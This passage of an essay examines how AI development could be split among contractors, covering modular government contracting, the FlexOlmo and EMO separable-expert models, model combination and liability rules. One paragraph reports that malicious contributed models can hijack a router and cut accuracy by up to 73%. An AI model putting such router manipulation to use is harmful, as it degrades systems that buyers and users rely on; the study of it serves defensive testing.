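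Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes something similar for governments. It sketches an international project to build AGI, an AI system that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would contract development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, chosen by a two-thirds majority. The proposal spreads data centres across the founding countries and, if technically feasible, splits the encrypted weights among them, but it does not divide development by component. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, so the omission may not reflect a considered view. Still, the proposal shows that a project can divide control of a model among countries without dividing the work of making it.

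#### What US government contracts can teach

The US government has been trying to buy large computer systems in pieces for three decades. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 encouraged agencies to use modular contracting, which means buying a system in separate increments meant to work together. The government then added modular contracting to its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) (*Federal Acquisition Regulation; Modular Contracting*, Federal Register, 1998).

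The section of the FAR called *39.103 Modular contracting* contains several terms that an AI buyer could copy:

- Each increment must work without any later one.
- Its requirements should cover how it will connect to later increments.
- The government must be free to stop buying after any increment.
- Where practicable, agencies should sign the contract within 180 days of inviting bids and schedule delivery within 18 months.

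Most agencies now work from a shorter text, *FAR Overhaul*, which moves the rule to section 39.102. It requires increments to be compatible with both earlier and later ones, but no longer requires contracts to leave the government free to stop. It also drops the advice to isolate and avoid custom-designed components. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that virtually all agencies have adopted the overhaul texts. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposes a permanent rewrite that includes this part of the FAR. Whatever the federal rule, an AI buyer would do well to keep the right to stop, because it limits the loss if the first delivery is disappointing.

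The first term rules out many of the obvious ways to divide AI development. A dataset or a set of RL tasks is useless until someone trains a model on it. A working model would qualify, so the buyer could order a small complete model first and then a series of better ones, instead of ordering data from one firm and training from another. If the third version fails, the buyer still has the second. But each version has to go through all the stages again, so this costs more than building the final model once.

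Government projects provide only limited evidence that increments work, partly because agencies were slow to use them. Government policy required technology projects to plan to deliver working functions every six months. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reviewed 89 projects at five agencies and found that about three quarters had no such plan.

HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, shows what can go wrong without an integrator. The health department's inspector general counted 60 contracts for the site and found that no lead integrator had coordinated the contractors before the launch in October 2013. The site failed for most visitors, and within a month the government had appointed one of the contractors to oversee the repairs. The GAO found that the government's commitments for the main system rose from $56 million in September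 2011 to more than $209 million in February 2014, mostly because requirements changed, and that weak oversight made the increase worse.

This was not a fair test of modular contracting, because the parts had to work together from the first day instead of arriving in usable increments. Dividing a project among many firms keeps the buyer from depending on any one of them, but somebody still has to make the parts work together. If no contract assigns that job, the buyer has to do it.

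### Building a model from separable parts

The methods so far take the design of the model as given. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, changed the design so that several organisations could each train part of a model on private data without sharing it. Their system, FlexOlmo, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called the router picks the experts for each token. Ordinarily a developer trains all the experts and the router together. FlexOlmo separates the work in four steps:

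1. One organisation trains a shared model on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy of this model and adds a new expert beside the original one. The owner trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, and leaves everything else fixed, including the attention layers, which let the model relate each token to earlier ones.
3. The owners hand over their experts and router entries but keep their data.
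4. The integrator puts all the experts into one model and combines their entries into a single router.

Each entry is a list of numbers that describes the kind of text its expert suits. To score an expert, the router multiplies each number in its entry by the matching number in a list that describes the current token, then adds the results. If the token is (1, 2), a public expert with entry (1, 1) scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a mathematics expert with entry (0, 2) scores 0 + 4 = 4. The owners' experts never compete with each other in training, so the router subtracts a little from each of their scores to keep them from being chosen too easily. With 0.5 subtracted, the mathematics expert scores 3.5, which is still higher than the public expert's 3.

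The fixed public model serves as the interface between experts. Each new expert learns to work with it, which makes the experts more likely to work with each other. When the team trained experts without the fixed model, their average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. In both cases, the router had no final adjustment on public text.

The main comparison used public text plus separate datasets for mathematics, programming and education. Joint training on all the data took about twice as much computing as FlexOlmo, so the team also trained a joint model on half the data, with the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo.

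| Model | Average over 24 tests | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, equal computing, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, all the data, about twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The separately trained model therefore scored 3.7 points lower on average than one trained jointly on the same data, and almost 10 points lower in programming. With equal computing, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher on average but still lower in programming. The programming expert scored 22.4 on its own, 5 points more than the combined model, so a supplier paid for the programming score could meet its target when tested alone and miss it after integration. If an owner refuses to share its data, joint training is impossible and the relevant comparison is with the public model, which FlexOlmo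 beats easily.

Later, the team combined the public expert with seven others, including one trained on news. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. Removing experts this way helps a buyer find out what each supplier contributed. Testing every combination of seven suppliers' experts takes 128 evaluations and no new training, whereas an ordinary model would need a separate training run for each combination. Withholding payment also becomes more effective, because the buyer can remove a suspect part and see whether the fault disappears.

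FlexOlmo still depends on one large public model, shared by all the experts, that nobody can divide this way. Training it took 1 trillion tokens, compared with 400 billion for all the experts together. If a better public model became available, the owners would probably have to retrain their experts. Running the eight-expert model also uses 20 billion weights per token, almost three times as many as the public model alone.

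Keeping the data in-house also doesn't make it completely private. When the team gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced the next part almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that data. And because the team trained every expert itself, the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a careless or dishonest supplier.

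*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) argues that fixed subject divisions, such as mathematics or news, limit how well a model can learn. Two of the three researchers also worked on FlexOlmo. Their model, also called EMO, forms its own divisions. During training, all the tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts, so related documents come to use the same ones. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's score by about 1 point, compared with more than 10 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests.

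EMO's parts can be used separately, but one developer has to train them together. In a first attempt to work on parts separately, the team took out 32 of the model's 128 experts, fine-tuned them and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own. This suggests that a buyer could one day send a group of experts to a contractor for improvement and keep some, but not all, of the gain after putting them back.

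A buyer can also combine whole models, as Feng and colleagues did. Their best systems scored 17% higher than Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with more than twice as many weights as their 32 smaller models have in total. They did not train one model on all the contributors' data for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much performance a buyer loses when contributors train models separately.

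The three best methods also trained the contributed models further, so the suppliers' original work changed during integration. Routing, which sends each question to the most suitable model, keeps the parts separate, but it worked less well as the number of models grew. It was also easy to abuse. When two of eight models were malicious, one router sent them most of the questions, and its accuracy fell by up to 73%. A supplier could also take over a routing system by contributing many copies of one model. Methods that combined several models' answers were more resistant to abuse. A buyer who chooses separable parts should therefore test how the router handles a bad part, as well as testing the parts themselves.

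### When every supplier disowns the result

Dividing the work can also leave nobody feeling responsible for harm. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power or responsibility. Some thought the people before or after them in the supply chain should deal with such questions.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this problem arises partly from limits on what each firm can see. They imagine an employee who tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One program retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, the company's server supplies a crisis plan, and a language model writes the reply. As a result, a passing complaint becomes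 a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, and an audit of any one might find nothing wrong. Testing the whole chatbot could reveal the bad result but not necessarily its cause.

Departments in a large firm also blame each other, but an outsider who suffers harm can hold the firm responsible without knowing which department was at fault. A contract that names an integrator can give the buyer much the same protection. The integrator then needs contracts that require suppliers to report changes, keep records of what they delivered and cooperate in an investigation. Neumann and Singh recommend research on tracing data and changes through the whole chain, which would make such records more useful.

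The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that sells such a system under its own name, called the provider, has to meet the Act's requirements for the whole system, even if it bought most of the parts. Another firm can become the provider by putting its name on the system or changing it substantially. When these rules take effect, the provider will need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are mostly exempt. Makers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to give documentation to firms that build on those models.

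These duties make it harder for a provider to claim ignorance, but a supplier can hand over every required document without anyone noticing that its part conflicts with another. The Act also leaves the firms to decide who pays when that happens.

The EU's revised product liability directive covers some of the resulting harm. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim against the maker of the component or the maker of the product. Each firm liable for the same damage can be made to pay all of it, so the victim doesn't have to divide the blame between them. The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their property or personal data, but not a business's losses when a model it bought performs badly. A firm that has paid a victim must still prove another firm's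 share of the blame to recover any of the money, which will require the suppliers' records and the results of its combined trials.
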